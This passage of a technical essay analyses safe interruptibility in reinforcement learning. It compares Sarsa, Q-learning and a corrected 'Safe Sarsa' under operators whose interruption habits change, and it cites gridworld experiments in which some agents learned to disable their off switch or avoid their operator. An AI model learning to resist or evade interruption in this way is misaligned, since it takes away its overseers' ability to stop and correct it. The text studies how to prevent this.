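In the two-state example, a Sarsa agent with a constant exploration rate ε randomly takes b in s2 with probability ε/2, which affects its values in the same way as an interruption with that probability. If ε is above 0.6, the agent learns to avoid s2 even without an operator. At ε = 0.1, it ranks the actions correctly, but its base policy is worth only about 1.96 in s1 instead of 2, and more training does not remove the difference. Q-learning with the same constant ε would still learn the correct action values, although its base policy would also keep taking random actions.

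Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa can converge even if the agent never stops exploring. If the agent always gives fixed probabilities to its first-ranked action, its second-ranked action and so on, as an ε-greedy agent with constant ε does, Sarsa converges to the best ranking for an agent that has to act this way. Safe Sarsa should inherit the result, since its update draws from the same policy. A designer who wants the robot to keep exploring forever might prefer this ranking, because it keeps the robot away from places where its own random moves are dangerous. But the ranking would not meet the definition of safe interruptibility, because the definition compares the base policy with π∗, which never explores.

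Theorem 17 gives no rate of convergence, and the existing finite-time analyses of Sarsa do not provide one. Nanda and Chen point out that these analyses do not ensure convergence to Q∗, because Sarsa reaches Q∗ only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy.

### What an implementer needs

The new update line looks almost the same as the old one, but after the environment returns s′, the learner needs a fresh action sampled from the base policy at s′, before any override. A running system may not expose this action. If the control software only provides a function that returns the action after overrides, every call samples the interrupted policy.

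Sampling ã takes little computation with a table and an ε-greedy policy. The learner looks up the row for s′ and picks the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε, or a random action otherwise, without having to carry it out.

The learner also doesn't need to know whether an interruption happened, how likely one was or what the interruption policy is. Orseau and Armstrong describe the change as applying when the agent is interrupted, but their formula draws from the base policy at every step. In their framework the two versions agree on average, because an uninterrupted action is itself a draw from the base policy. Drawing every time is simpler, since a missing or wrong interruption flag then does no harm.

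Langlois and Everitt give pseudocode for both versions, calling Safe Sarsa "Virtual Sarsa" and ordinary Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa". Their agent passes its policy to the environment and then observes which action the environment executed. Empirical Sarsa's update requires the next executed action, so the agent must take the next step before it can update for the last one, whereas with Virtual Sarsa it can update as soon as it observes s′.

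Safe Sarsa can learn from a log that contains only states, executed actions and rewards if the learner can still query its policy. Otherwise, the log must also contain the proposed actions. The drone study by Conrad and colleagues has separate notation for the policy's proposal, the supervisor's command and the executed action, and a variable for who determined the executed action (0 for the policy, a positive number for each supervisor). If a log records these quantities, the proposal at s′ can serve as ã, as long as the policy has not changed much since the proposal was made.

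An implementer who can read the base policy's probabilities can avoid the random draw altogether. Expected Sarsa replaces Q(s′, ã) with the average over all next actions:

r + γ · Σ π(b | s′) · Q(s′, b), summing over all actions b

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the table is already correct. For a in s1, sampling a single next action gives a target of 2 in 95% of cases and 1.5 in the rest, while Expected Sarsa always gives 1.975. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* that Expected Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Sarsa and that its updates have lower variance. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, which permits a learning rate of 1. For Expected Sarsa to be safely interruptible, the probabilities in its sum must come from the base policy. If they came from the interrupted policy, the average would restore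 the bias that Safe Sarsa removes.

One reason to repair Sarsa instead of using Q-learning, which Langlois and Everitt mention, is that Sarsa's update only samples an action and does not have to search for the best one. This could matter if there are very many actions. It helps an ε-greedy agent with a table very little, because that agent has to find the best action anyway in order to act.

They also object to explaining the results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. They classify Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. The same algorithm counts as off-policy under the definition in Singh and colleagues, which allows an off-policy rule to use actions that the agent did not execute. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the warning is useful in practice because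 the outcome depends on whether the next action in the update comes from before or after the override, and an engineer can't determine that from a label such as "on-policy".

### The repair in experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes one for interruptions. The agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it on the way unless it first disables the off switch. Langlois and Everitt trained several algorithms on it for 100 million steps, with 15 independent runs of each. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa typically left the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa learned to disable it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that searches directly for the policy with the most reward.

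Late in training, Virtual Sarsa's probability of disabling the switch rose again. Langlois and Everitt think the rise probably occurred because a fixed learning rate made training unstable, since individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. A fixed rate violates the theorem's condition on the squares of the learning rates, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that Safe Sarsa can be fragile under settings that practitioners often use.

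The repair also reduces the agent's reward. In the two-state example, a Safe Sarsa agent does not learn to avoid its operator, so it keeps going into s2 even though the operator stops it almost every time. With p close to 1, it collects about 1.33, while the ordinary Sarsa agent that stays in s1 collects 1.8.

In another of the gridworlds, the same indifference to altered actions is a fault. A bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. In a simplified version of this task, Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they treated the random moves like an operator's overrides. Langlois and Everitt argue that a designer can correct this by recording the action the agent proposed instead of the one it executed. The random moves then become part of the environment's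 response to the agent's choice, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid them. The designer therefore has to decide, for each source of altered actions, whether the agent should learn from it.

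## Which steps of the proofs need the operator's behaviour to stay fixed?

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa converge to the optimal values even if the operator keeps changing her rule for interrupting and bases it on everything that has happened so far, as long as she affects the agent only by forcing its actions. Ordinary Sarsa does need her behaviour to settle. Orseau and Armstrong assume in their theorems for MDPs that the initiation function I and the interruption policy depend only on the current state, and state in a footnote, without proof, that most of the results hold more generally. The arguments below for changing operators extend their proofs and are not in their paper.

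### Where the human enters the model

Orseau and Armstrong explain in Remark 2 of their paper that I and θ give the probability that the override takes effect once somebody has pressed the button, not how often a human presses it. They therefore count I and θ as "part of the agent and not of the environment". In El Mhamdi and colleagues' version, the agent observes at each step whether the button is pushed or released, and I turns this observation into a 1 or a 0.

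The agent then observes the press itself, so the press is part of the environment. In an MDP, the state must include the press. The probability of a press can depend only on the current state and action, and that dependence must be the same at every step.

Suppose the operator presses the button 90% of the time when the warehouse robot goes out in the rain. In the MDP, going out in the rain leads to the state "outside, raining, pressed" with probability 0.9 and to "outside, raining, not pressed" with probability 0.1. If she later presses only half the time, both probabilities become 0.5, and the environment is a different MDP. Read literally, the theorem for Q-learning does not cover this change. It also does not cover an operator who presses because the robot dropped a box an hour ago, unless the state includes a record of the drop.

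This condition is easy to overlook because the convergence theorem does not list it separately. A recent version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, bounded rewards and the usual learning rates, and places no other restriction on how the agent chooses its actions. But the theorem also assumes a finite MDP with fixed transition probabilities, and these include the operator's habits if the button is part of the state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives the usual explanation that Q-learning is safely interruptible because it is indifferent to the behaviour policy (the policy that produces the data). That is correct for an operator who acts through the policy, but it does not settle what happens when her button presses are part of the transitions.

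Footnote 3 concerns an operator who acts through the policy. Orseau and Armstrong say they made I and the interruption policy depend only on the current state to simplify the proofs. They add that letting I depend on the past "would not break the Markovian assumption as it influences the ...", but they do not list which results would still hold if it did.

A changing operator can therefore be modelled either as a changing I or as changing transition probabilities for a button in the state. The footnote covers only a changing I. Outside the MDP theorems, the paper already allows I to change, because its general definition makes I a function of the whole history. The length of the history gives the time, so a single function I can describe an operator who interrupts often in the first month and rarely afterwards.

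### Infinite exploration

Let I and π_INT be any functions of the time and the history hₜ. At step t, in state s, the probability that the agent executes action a is

P(a | hₜ) = θₜ · I(hₜ) · π_INT(a | hₜ) + (1 − θₜ · I(hₜ)) · π(a | s) ≥ (1 − θₜ) · ε/m

This is the same bound as for an operator who looks only at the state, and it holds for the same reasons. The bound does not depend on what she did at earlier steps or why.

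This bound again implies infinitely many tries, by the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma. Singh and colleagues apply the lemma with the choice of action allowed to depend on any statistics computed from the full history, which covers an operator who uses the history. The visit-based schedule therefore still works.

The agent also still reaches every state infinitely often, because that argument uses the environment's transitions, and forced actions do not change which transitions are possible. The schedule based on log t also remains valid, since its proof multiplies the same one-step bound over 2M steps.

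Orseau and Armstrong's weak theorem for an idealised agent in computable environments needs no extension to cover an operator whose behaviour changes. The proof depends on the operator only through the probability that τ steps in a row pass without an interruption, which is at least (1 − θ)^τ for any I. But the theorem requires a deterministic, computable environment. If the button presses are part of the agent's observations, a deterministic program would have to generate them, which is a poor description of a human operator.

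The exploration bound depends on how the machine applies the cap. Orseau and Armstrong make one new random draw at each step. If an operator whose press has failed can press again within the same step and get a second draw, both presses fail with probability (1 − θ)². With c = c′ = 1, the guaranteed probability at the n-th visit then drops from 1/(mn) to 1/(mn√n). This rate is too low to guarantee infinite exploration, and is the same rate that a cap of 1 − 1/n gives with a single draw.

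An override that automatically lasts two steps can do the same damage. If the robot always passes through one state on its way to another, and the operator calls for an override in both, the robot acts for itself in the later state only if both draws fail to trigger an override. A cap that rises more slowly, 1 − 1/n^(1/4), restores the guarantee but makes the button less reliable. At the 10,000th visit, the cap is 0.9 instead of 0.99. The operator can still hold the button down for as long as she likes, provided the machine makes a new draw at every step. A designer who builds in longer overrides has to account for them when calculating the cap.

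### A fixed point that all pressing habits share

The fixed point of Q-learning does not change if only the initiation function I or the interruption policy changes, because neither appears in the Bellman operator H. These changes affect only which entries the agent updates and when, and under Tsitsiklis's theorem that choice can depend on the past.

If the state includes the button, the proof needs a separate argument, because a change in the operator's habits then changes H. A state now consists of the robot's physical situation x and whether the button is pressed. Let β be the probability that the operator has pressed the button when the robot arrives in its next situation x′. This probability may depend on the time, on x′ and on the whole past. Assume that, given the action the robot executes, the button affects neither the reward nor the probabilities of the next situation, so a press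 can only force an action.

Let q(x, a) be the optimal values for the same task without a button. Give the pressed and unpressed versions of each situation the same entries, q(x, a). This table satisfies the Bellman equation for an agent that nobody interrupts:

r(x, a) + γ · expected value of [ β · max over b of q(x′, b) + (1 − β) · max over b of q(x′, b) ] = q(x, a)

The two maxima are equal because, without interruptions, the agent can choose any action whether or not somebody has pressed the button, so β cancels. In the two-state example, where the operator interrupts in s2, the Q-learning target for action a in s1 is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether she presses the button always, never or only on some days.

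Each pressing habit therefore gives a different Bellman operator, but all of these operators have the same fixed point Q∗. Singh and colleagues reproduce a convergence result by Bertsekas that fits this case. It allows a different operator Hₜ at every step. Besides the usual conditions on the learning rates and the noise, it requires a single table Q∗ and a single factor γ below 1 such that

max |HₜQₜ − Q∗| ≤ γ · max |Qₜ − Q∗| for every t

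The contraction argument for H proves this inequality too, since it works for any probabilities of the next states.

The stochastic convergence lemma in Orseau and Armstrong's own proof leads to the same conclusion. Its third condition bounds the expected value of the error term Fₜ given the past. The probabilities used to compute that expected value can change from step to step, as long as the bound holds at each one.

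The cancellation depends on the assumption that a press only forces an action. Suppose each press in s2 also reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, perhaps because the alarm drains its battery. The optimal value of s1 is then 2 − β/15 for a constant β, and Q-learning's fixed point changes with the operator's behaviour.

If the table includes the button as part of the state and the operator stops pressing it in some situation, the agent sees the pressed version of that situation only finitely often, and those entries stay at their last values. This does not distort the other entries in the limit, because a state that the agent no longer enters no longer appears in any update. But if the operator presses again years later and the override fails, the agent has only old estimates to act on.

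A designer can avoid this by leaving the button out of the Q-table and sending its signal only to the mechanism that applies the override. The table loses no useful information, since the pressed and unpressed versions of each situation have the same optimal values. Changes in the operator's habits are then just changes in I, and the agent only has to explore the physical situations.

### Which comes first, the cap or the operator?

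The definition lets the designer choose the cap to fit the interruption scheme, which is awkward if the operator's behaviour can change.

An operator might call for an interruption on half of the agent's visits to a state, so that I = 0.5. A designer who relies on this can set θ to 1 immediately, because the agent still acts for itself on the other half. With two actions and ε = 1/√n, the expected number of tries of each action in the first 10,000 visits is at least about 50, and it keeps growing. This cap meets the definition for this operator. If she then starts to call for an interruption at every visit, the agent never again acts for itself in that state or tries an action that the interruption policy avoids.

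We can treat the operator before and after the change as one operator whose I depends on time. The definition then rules out the cap of 1, but the designer would have to know about the change before choosing the cap.

The schedules in Orseau and Armstrong's Proposition 11 remove this problem because each one works for every scheme, even if the operator knows the schedule when she decides how to behave.

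Even a theorem about every state-only scheme would not automatically cover an operator who switches between such schemes. The theorem would assume that each scheme runs forever, but the operator might keep switching, and her switches might depend on how the learning is going. The exploration argument above covers this case because it treats her switching as a single rule that depends on the history.

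El Mhamdi and colleagues describe safely interruptible systems as resilient to "Byzantine" operators, whose behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. With a single Q-learning agent, the uniform cap supports this claim for forced actions. A hostile operator can make learning extremely slow, but she cannot change what it converges to by choosing when to interrupt or what to make the agent do. The proof does not cover an operator who can also falsify the agent's records or alter its rewards.

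### Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Ordinary Sarsa's fixed point depends on the operator's habits, because its update target uses the next executed action, which the operator may have chosen. If the operator in the two-state example keeps switching between rare and frequent overrides, there is no single Q-table that the convergence lemma can use as the limit.

Sarsa still has a weaker guarantee. Two Q-learning processes bound its Q-values, one using the maximum over next actions and the other using the minimum. Both processes converge if exploration is infinite, whatever the operator does, so in the long run Sarsa's Q-values lie between the two limits, even if they never converge themselves.

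In the two-state example, Sarsa's value for a in s1 eventually stays between 1.33 and 2, and its value for b between 1.57 and 1.9, up to an arbitrarily small error. The lower bounds are the returns if the agent takes the worst available action at every later step. These bounds limit how far an operator can distort Sarsa's values, but because the ranges overlap, they don't determine which action Sarsa will prefer.

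The theorem that Sarsa is not safely interruptible also holds when the operator's behaviour may change, and this needs no further proof. Operators whose behaviour may change include those whose behaviour stays fixed, so an algorithm that is not safely interruptible with a fixed operator also fails the stricter requirement of being safely interruptible with all of them.

In Safe Sarsa, the operator does not influence the next action used in the update, and the bounds from the two Q-learning processes hold for any order of updates. Safe Sarsa therefore tolerates the same changes as Q-learning, including changes in when the operator presses the button, provided a press only forces an action.

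For other algorithms, the "neutral" condition of El Mhamdi and colleagues is a quick check. An update passes if, for a given state, executed action and table, it does not depend on θ. Setting θ to 0 removes the operator, so an update that passes has the same distribution as it would without her, for any I and any interruption policy. The condition applies to each step separately, so the interruption scheme can change between steps. Passing the check does not show that the algorithm converges, which needs a separate proof.

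### What still has to stay fixed

The proofs also need the task to stay the same. Orseau and Armstrong write that the real issue arises when an agent keeps learning and adapting in a changing environment, but their theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a single MDP. The learning rates the theorems require would also make an agent slow to adapt to a change. With a rate of 1/(k + 1) after k updates, a Q-value that has been updated 10,000 times needs about 10,000 more updates to move halfway to a new value.

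Q-learning can still converge under some kinds of change. In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023), Kara and Yüksel study environments in which the next state and reward may depend on the whole past. With the same kind of averaging learning rates, the table converges if, for every state and action, the average reward and the frequencies of the next states converge over the steps on which the agent executes that action in that state. The table's limit is the optimal values of an MDP built from these averages.

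A reward that alternates between 1 and 0 on successive tries meets the condition. The condition fails if the reward stays at 1 for one try, at 0 for two, at 1 for four, and so on in blocks of doubling length, because the running average then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

This kind of convergence is not enough for safe interruptibility. The averages include only the steps on which the agent executes the action, so an operator who overrides the action mainly when it would have gone well lowers its average reward. The limit then depends on when she tends to override the action. In an MDP, she can lower the average this way only if she knows more about the coming outcome than the state contains.

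The agent must also record its executed actions correctly. Otherwise, a change in the operator's behaviour moves the fixed point even for Q-learning. The convergence lemma allows an error that fades to zero, so occasional logging mistakes do no lasting harm if their share of the updates to each entry goes to zero. A logging fault that occurs at every interruption does not fade in this way, because it becomes more frequent as the cap on the probability of interruption rises.

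None of these arguments shows how fast learning converges. Nanda and Chen point out that most finite-time results for Q-learning assume a stationary learning policy, so neither the agent nor an operator can change the policy during learning. Their result lets the policy change with the Q-table. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed to bring the expected largest error below ξ grows as 1/ξ², so halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

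Their analysis assumes that the policy is a smooth function of the Q-table and gives every action a probability of at least ε/m. Interruptions can break both assumptions. An operator may change her habits for reasons unrelated to the table, and as the cap θ rises towards 1, the guaranteed probability of each action falls to (1 − θ) · ε/m, which goes to zero. Their bound therefore does not carry over directly to interrupted learning.

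The table lists what the convergence arguments require. "Free" means that an element may depend on the time and the whole past, but not on future outcomes. For ordinary Sarsa, the conditions ensure convergence to some table of action values, which in general is not optimal.

| Element | Q-learning | Sarsa | Safe Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation function I | Free, between 0 and 1 | Must settle in each state | Free, between 0 and 1 |
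| Interruption policy | Free | Must settle in each state | Free |
| Interruption cap θ | Bounded: may vary below a schedule that ensures infinite exploration, but must rise to 1 | Same as Q-learning | Same as Q-learning |
| Pressing habits, if the button is in the state | Free if a press only forces an action | Must settle | Free if a press only forces an action |
| Other transition probabilities | Fixed for each state and executed action | Fixed for each state and executed action | Fixed for each state and executed action |
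| Rewards | Bounded, with a fixed average for each state and executed action | Same as Q-learning | Same as Q-learning |
| Record of executed actions | Correct, or with errors that fade to zero | Correct, including the next action | Correct, with the next action in the update drawn from the base policy |

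## What goes wrong when operators change their interruptions over time?

When an operator changes her pattern of interruptions for reasons of her own, the values ordinary Sarsa learns either shift with each new pattern or settle on a compromise between them. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa still update toward the right values, but their estimates can be wrong if her interruptions leave them too little experience of some action.

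### Do operators change their habits?

The best measurements come from people who supervise coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands for a programmer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around 10 sessions of experience with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

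Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the product's default settings make beginners more likely to approve each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two findings are compatible because a rate per turn and a count per session can move in opposite directions.

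*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and the rate was stable over the months of the study. The overall rate could stay stable even if every user's own rate changed, because newcomers keep joining while others gain experience.

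Neither study looks at what an agent learns from interruptions, but Anthropic's figures suggest that a fixed interruption rate is a poor assumption. In the two-state example, a rise from 5% to 9% would lower the value of passing through s2 only from 1.97 to 1.94. But the most common reason for interrupting in Anthropic's data, at 32%, was to supply missing context or a correction, so rates in some situations are probably far higher than the average.

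### Sarsa's moving target

Suppose the operator in the two-state example forces the worthless action in s2 with probability p, and alternates between being lenient (p = 0.1) and strict (p = 0.8). Passing through s2 is worth 1.93 while she is lenient and 1.47 while she is strict, compared with 1.8 for staying in s1. An agent that takes the interruptions into account should therefore pass through s2 while she is lenient and stay in s1 while she is strict.

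Whether Sarsa does this depends on the length of each block and on the learning rate. Suppose the rate is fixed at 0.1 and the agent has learned the lenient values, 1.93 for going to s2 and 1.87 for staying in s1. When the operator turns strict, two interruptions in a row lower the value of going to s2 to 1.85, so the agent begins to stay in s1.

Sarsa can learn to avoid the operator within a few trips, but it takes much longer to learn that she has relaxed. After a long strict block, the entry for going has fallen to 1.55, and raising it above 1.8 takes about 12 lenient tries. By then, the agent makes these tries only when it explores. If it explores on one step in ten and picks at random between two actions, 12 tries take about 240 steps.

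With blocks of several thousand steps, the preference flips every time. If the blocks last only a few steps and the learning rate shrinks, the table hardly moves within a block, and Sarsa learns as if p were constant at its average. With equal blocks the average is 0.45, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the agent settles on staying in s1 and remains there through the lenient blocks too. (At a fixed rate of 0.1, noise would still flip its preference now and then.)

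| Learner and operator | Value of going to s2 | Value of staying in s1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, p = 0.1 throughout | 1.93 | 1.87 | Go |
| Sarsa, p = 0.8 throughout | 1.55 | 1.80 | Stay |
| Sarsa, short equal blocks of both | 1.725 | 1.80 | Stay |
| Q-learning, any of these | 2 | 1.90 | Go |

The second row has 1.55 instead of 1.47 because Sarsa's entry is for going to s2 once and then staying in s1, while 1.47 is the return from going to s2 repeatedly.

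The threshold makes the compromise sensitive to small changes in the operator's routine. If she is strict on one day a week, the average p is 0.2 and the agent goes to s2 all week. With two strict days, the average is exactly 0.3 and the choices tie. With three, the agent stays in s1 all week, including the four days when going to s2 would be better.

The same operator can produce both patterns at different times. Suppose she changes her habit once a month and the agent uses learning rates of 1/(k + 1) after k updates. In the first months, a single block contains most of the agent's experience, so the agent's preference flips. After 10,000 tries, a block of 100 tries moves the entry only about 1% of the way to its new target, and the flipping stops. To keep the preference flipping forever, the operator would have to make her blocks longer and longer. For example, if each block contains nine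 times as many tries as all earlier blocks together, each block moves the entry 90% of the way to its new target.

The operator's interruptions don't affect the update targets of Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, so both keep going to s2. They collect 1.93 in lenient blocks and 1.47 in strict ones, an average of 1.7. A Sarsa agent that switched at exactly the right moments would average about 1.87.

The definition of safe interruptibility excludes that flexibility. If the operator left for good during a lenient block, the flipping Sarsa agent would be behaving optimally, but if she left during a strict block, it would needlessly avoid s2, at a loss of 0.2, until its own exploration corrected the table.

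### An action the agent never gets to try

Q-learning's fixed target helps only if the agent can sample it. Suppose that the interruption cap is 1 from the first day and that the operator interrupts at every visit to s2. The agent then never tries action a there, and its entry for a in s2 stays at the initial guess, q₀. The learned values for s1 are

going to s2: 1 + 0.5 · max(q₀, value of b in s2)

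staying in s1: 0.9 + 0.5 · (value of s1)

An agent that stays gets 1.8. Going looks better only if 1 + 0.5 · q₀ > 1.8, where q₀ is the agent's guess for the value of a in s2. The agent therefore goes to s2 if its guess is above 1.6 and avoids s2 if its guess is below 1.6. The correct value is 2, but no experience will ever move the guess towards it.

Designers often initialize the table to zeros. The highest entry in s2 is then 0.9, for the forced action b, so going has a value of 1.45 and staying has a value of 1.8. Interrupted Sarsa converges to these same values as p approaches 1. Q-learning with a cap of 1 and a table of zeros therefore learns to avoid its operator, as Sarsa does.

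A high guess gives the right behaviour in this environment by luck. If q₀ is 10, the agent values going to s2 at 6, although no policy can earn more than 2. If a in s2 paid nothing, passing through s2 would be worth only 1.33 even without an operator, and the agent should stay in s1. With a guess above 1.6, it would still go to s2 forever. Designers sometimes choose high initial guesses so that the agent tries everything once and then lowers its estimates. That method fails here because the operator prevents the agent from trying a in s2.

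If the operator becomes strict only after a while, the outcome depends on when. Suppose the table starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and staying in s1 already has its value of 1.8. Each uninterrupted try of a in s2 then moves its entry a tenth of the way towards 1.9. The entry is 1.58 after 17 tries and 1.61 after 18. If the operator starts interrupting every time after the 17th try, the agent avoids s2 for good, but one more uninterrupted try would have prevented this.

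A cap that starts below 1 prevents such accidents, but operators are unlikely to accept an unreliable button for a robot at the edge of a cliff. Such a button may be tolerable for slower dangers, because each step brings a new random draw. With a cap of 0.9, an operator who holds the button down has a 0.999 probability of at least one successful draw within three steps, or 0.3 seconds if the robot chooses an action ten times a second.

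The missing experience can also come from elsewhere, since the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not depend on who chooses the actions. The operator could include action a in her interruption policy, say once in every hundred interruptions. This gives the agent infinite exploration in s2 even with a cap of 1. She can pick a moment when she is ready for the consequences, as long as her choice doesn't depend on how well the action is about to turn out. A designer could also run the robot in a fenced test area first and make the button fully reliable afterwards. In the two-state example 18 tries would be enough, but in a real task nobody knows the number in advance.

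None of this works for an action that nobody would ever permit, such as driving off the cliff. The agent does not need the action's exact value, but its estimate still affects the values it assigns to the states leading to that action. The designer therefore has to choose the estimate deliberately instead of leaving it at the software's initial value.

### How long learning takes

Changing interruptions also make it hard to say when learning will finish. The closest result is Nanda and Chen's bound for a policy that changes with the Q-table. Their agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses a "softmax" rule, which favors higher-valued actions but gives every action some chance.

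Their one assumption about the environment is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's communicating condition. With a fixed learning rate α, the expected squared error then has two parts. The part due to the initial guesses shrinks by a constant factor per step, while the part due to noise stays roughly proportional to α. A smaller α gives a more accurate table but takes longer, so the number of steps needed for an error of ξ grows as 1/ξ².

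The bound deteriorates very quickly when exploration is weak. Write λ = ε/m for the smallest probability of any action, and r for a number of steps within which an exploring agent can get from any state to any other. The number of steps in the bound then grows at least as fast as

1/λ^(4r + 2)

In the two-state example, r is 1, so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 64. If we simply replaced λ with (1 − θ) · ε/m, the guarantee for an interrupted agent, a cap of θ = 0.99 would multiply the bound by at least 10¹².

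The real slowdown is probably much smaller than the bound suggests. Nanda and Chen test their theory on a ring of 20 states, where one of the ten actions moves the agent to the next state and the other nine leave it in place. They set ε to 0.1 and choose initial values that make staying look better than moving. Until the agent corrects its ranking, it moves on about 1% of its steps, so a lap takes about 2,000 steps, compared with 200 for an agent that acts at random. Their simulation confirms that the ε-greedy agent learns more slowly. An operator who held the agent in place 90% of the time would lengthen the lap to 20,000 steps. Halving ε would double the time for a lap, but it would multiply the bound by more than 10²³, because r is 19 on this ring.

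The theorem assumes that the policy is a smooth function of the Q-table. An outside operator violates this assumption, and so does the ε-greedy agent of the 2016 proofs, because its policy changes abruptly when a different action becomes the highest-valued one. Nanda and Chen write that, to their knowledge, nobody has given a finite-time analysis of Q-learning with ε-greedy policies. Their method might extend to an operator who rarely changes how she interrupts, since it bounds the extra error from each policy change by the size of that change.

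Results for a fixed policy are sharper. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proves that, up to constants and logarithms, an error of ξ takes

1/((1 − γ)⁴ · μ · ξ²) + h

steps, where μ is the long-run share of steps that go to the rarest state-action pair. The term h is a waiting time, the longest expected time to reach one pair from another when the sequence of steps runs backwards. Suppose that the agent in the two-state example acts at random and the operator calls for an interruption at every visit to s2. With a cap fixed at 0.99, the share for a in s2 drops from 1/6 to 1/600, so the first term becomes 100 times larger. This is a far milder penalty than 10¹², but it requires that neither the agent nor the operator ever change their behaviour.

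A cap that rises to 1 violates even the weaker conditions in this literature. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the analysis of Q-learning also works with a finite "cover time", a fixed number of steps within which the agent tries every action in every state with probability at least 1/2. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, the visit-based schedule of Proposition 11 guarantees only a 1/(2n) chance of trying a given action at the n-th visit to a state. After 10,000 visits, the agent may need another 30,000 for an even chance of trying that action again, and after a million visits it may need another three million, so no fixed number of steps is long enough.

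No one seems to have published a finite-time bound for an outside operator with a rising cap, and under this schedule a bound of the usual form cannot exist. When rewards are noisy, halving the error in an entry takes about four times as many tries, which means four times as many steps if tries come at a steady rate. Under this schedule, an action that the operator never forces and the agent ranks low gets about 5 tries in the first 10,000 visits, but it would take more than 10¹⁶ visits to get 20 tries.

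This may do little harm if the action is inferior, since the agent only needs to rank it below the best one. It is dangerous when the action is good but the agent's initial guess of its value is low.

### Interruptions on a timetable

Some changes in an operator's behaviour are regular enough to predict, such as the nightly switch-off at 2am that Orseau and Armstrong left as an open problem. They also mention an agent that is told it will be interrupted at a precise time. In both cases they want the agent to prepare for the interruption without resisting it.

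An agent can prepare for an interruption only if it can predict it, so its state must include a clock or countdown. If the timetable is fixed, the operator's rule then depends only on the current state, as the 2016 theorems require. Peng's bound also allows sequences of states that repeat in a cycle, as they do when the state includes the hour. It therefore covers Q-learning under a nightly timetable if the agent's own policy is fixed and the agent still tries every action at every hour.

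Different algorithms learn different things from the clock. Suppose that in the two-state example the operator forces b in s2 only at 2am, and that the agent is in s1 one step earlier. Going to s2 immediately is worth about 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, while staying for one step and then going is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Sarsa learns to wait for this one step and to go to s2 at all other times. Q-learning with a suitable cap still values going immediately at 2, so it goes to s2 and is interrupted every night.

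Sarsa's behaviour here looks like the preparation that Orseau and Armstrong ask for, but Sarsa waits because the interruption reduces its reward. That would also give it an incentive to disable the clock.

A designer might separate the two motives through the reward function. The robot could lose reward for any box still in its hands at 2am, whether or not the switch-off takes effect that night. With Q-learning, the robot would then learn to put the boxes down in time, and it would gain nothing by blocking the switch-off, because it would lose the same reward with the power on.

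This solution needs a table with separate rows for 2am, which brings back the problem of untried actions. If the switch-off works every night, the agent never learns what its own actions at 2am are worth. With initial guesses of 0, Q-learning in the two-state example would value going to s2 just before 2am at 1.5 and staying at 1.9, as Sarsa does. To prevent this, the operators would occasionally have to let the robot run through the hour. They would also have to change the reward function whenever they moved the switch-off, and an agent with small learning rates would take a long time to adjust.

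## What if operators respond to what the agent does?

Operators usually interrupt because of something the agent has done, is about to do, or would do if they let it. Q-learning still converges to the optimal values Q∗ in all these cases, provided the operator changes only the agent's actions and a cap on interruptions still lets the agent try every action infinitely often. Ordinary Sarsa fails in new ways, because its values may have several possible limits or none.

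### Reacting to past behaviour

An operator who has watched the robot drop three boxes may stop it more readily the next time. Her initiation function I then depends on the history. The extended exploration argument already allows this, so Q-learning's guarantee holds under either cap in Proposition 11, for example 1 − c′/√n at the n-th visit to a state.

That argument only works in an MDP. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result without this restriction, Theorem 18, for an idealised agent in deterministic computable environments. There, the next observation, the interruption initiation function I and the interruption policy may all depend on everything that has happened so far.

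The agent works through a fixed list of all such environments. It discards every environment that its observations contradict and follows the optimal policy for the first one left. It also occasionally takes a burst of random actions, which might reveal that this environment is the wrong one. A burst starts at step t with probability about 1/(2√t) and lasts log t steps, so bursts take up about 1.2% of the first million steps.

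The agent must eventually settle on one environment, because the true one is on the list and no observation ever contradicts it. Suppose that it settles on a wrong one whose policy stays worse than the optimal policy by some fixed amount on average. Then, on a fixed share of all steps, some sequence of τ actions would expose the error. With m actions to choose from, and whatever the operator reacts to, a burst that starts at such a step follows this sequence, without a single interruption, with a probability of roughly at least

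(1/m)^τ · (1 − θ)^τ

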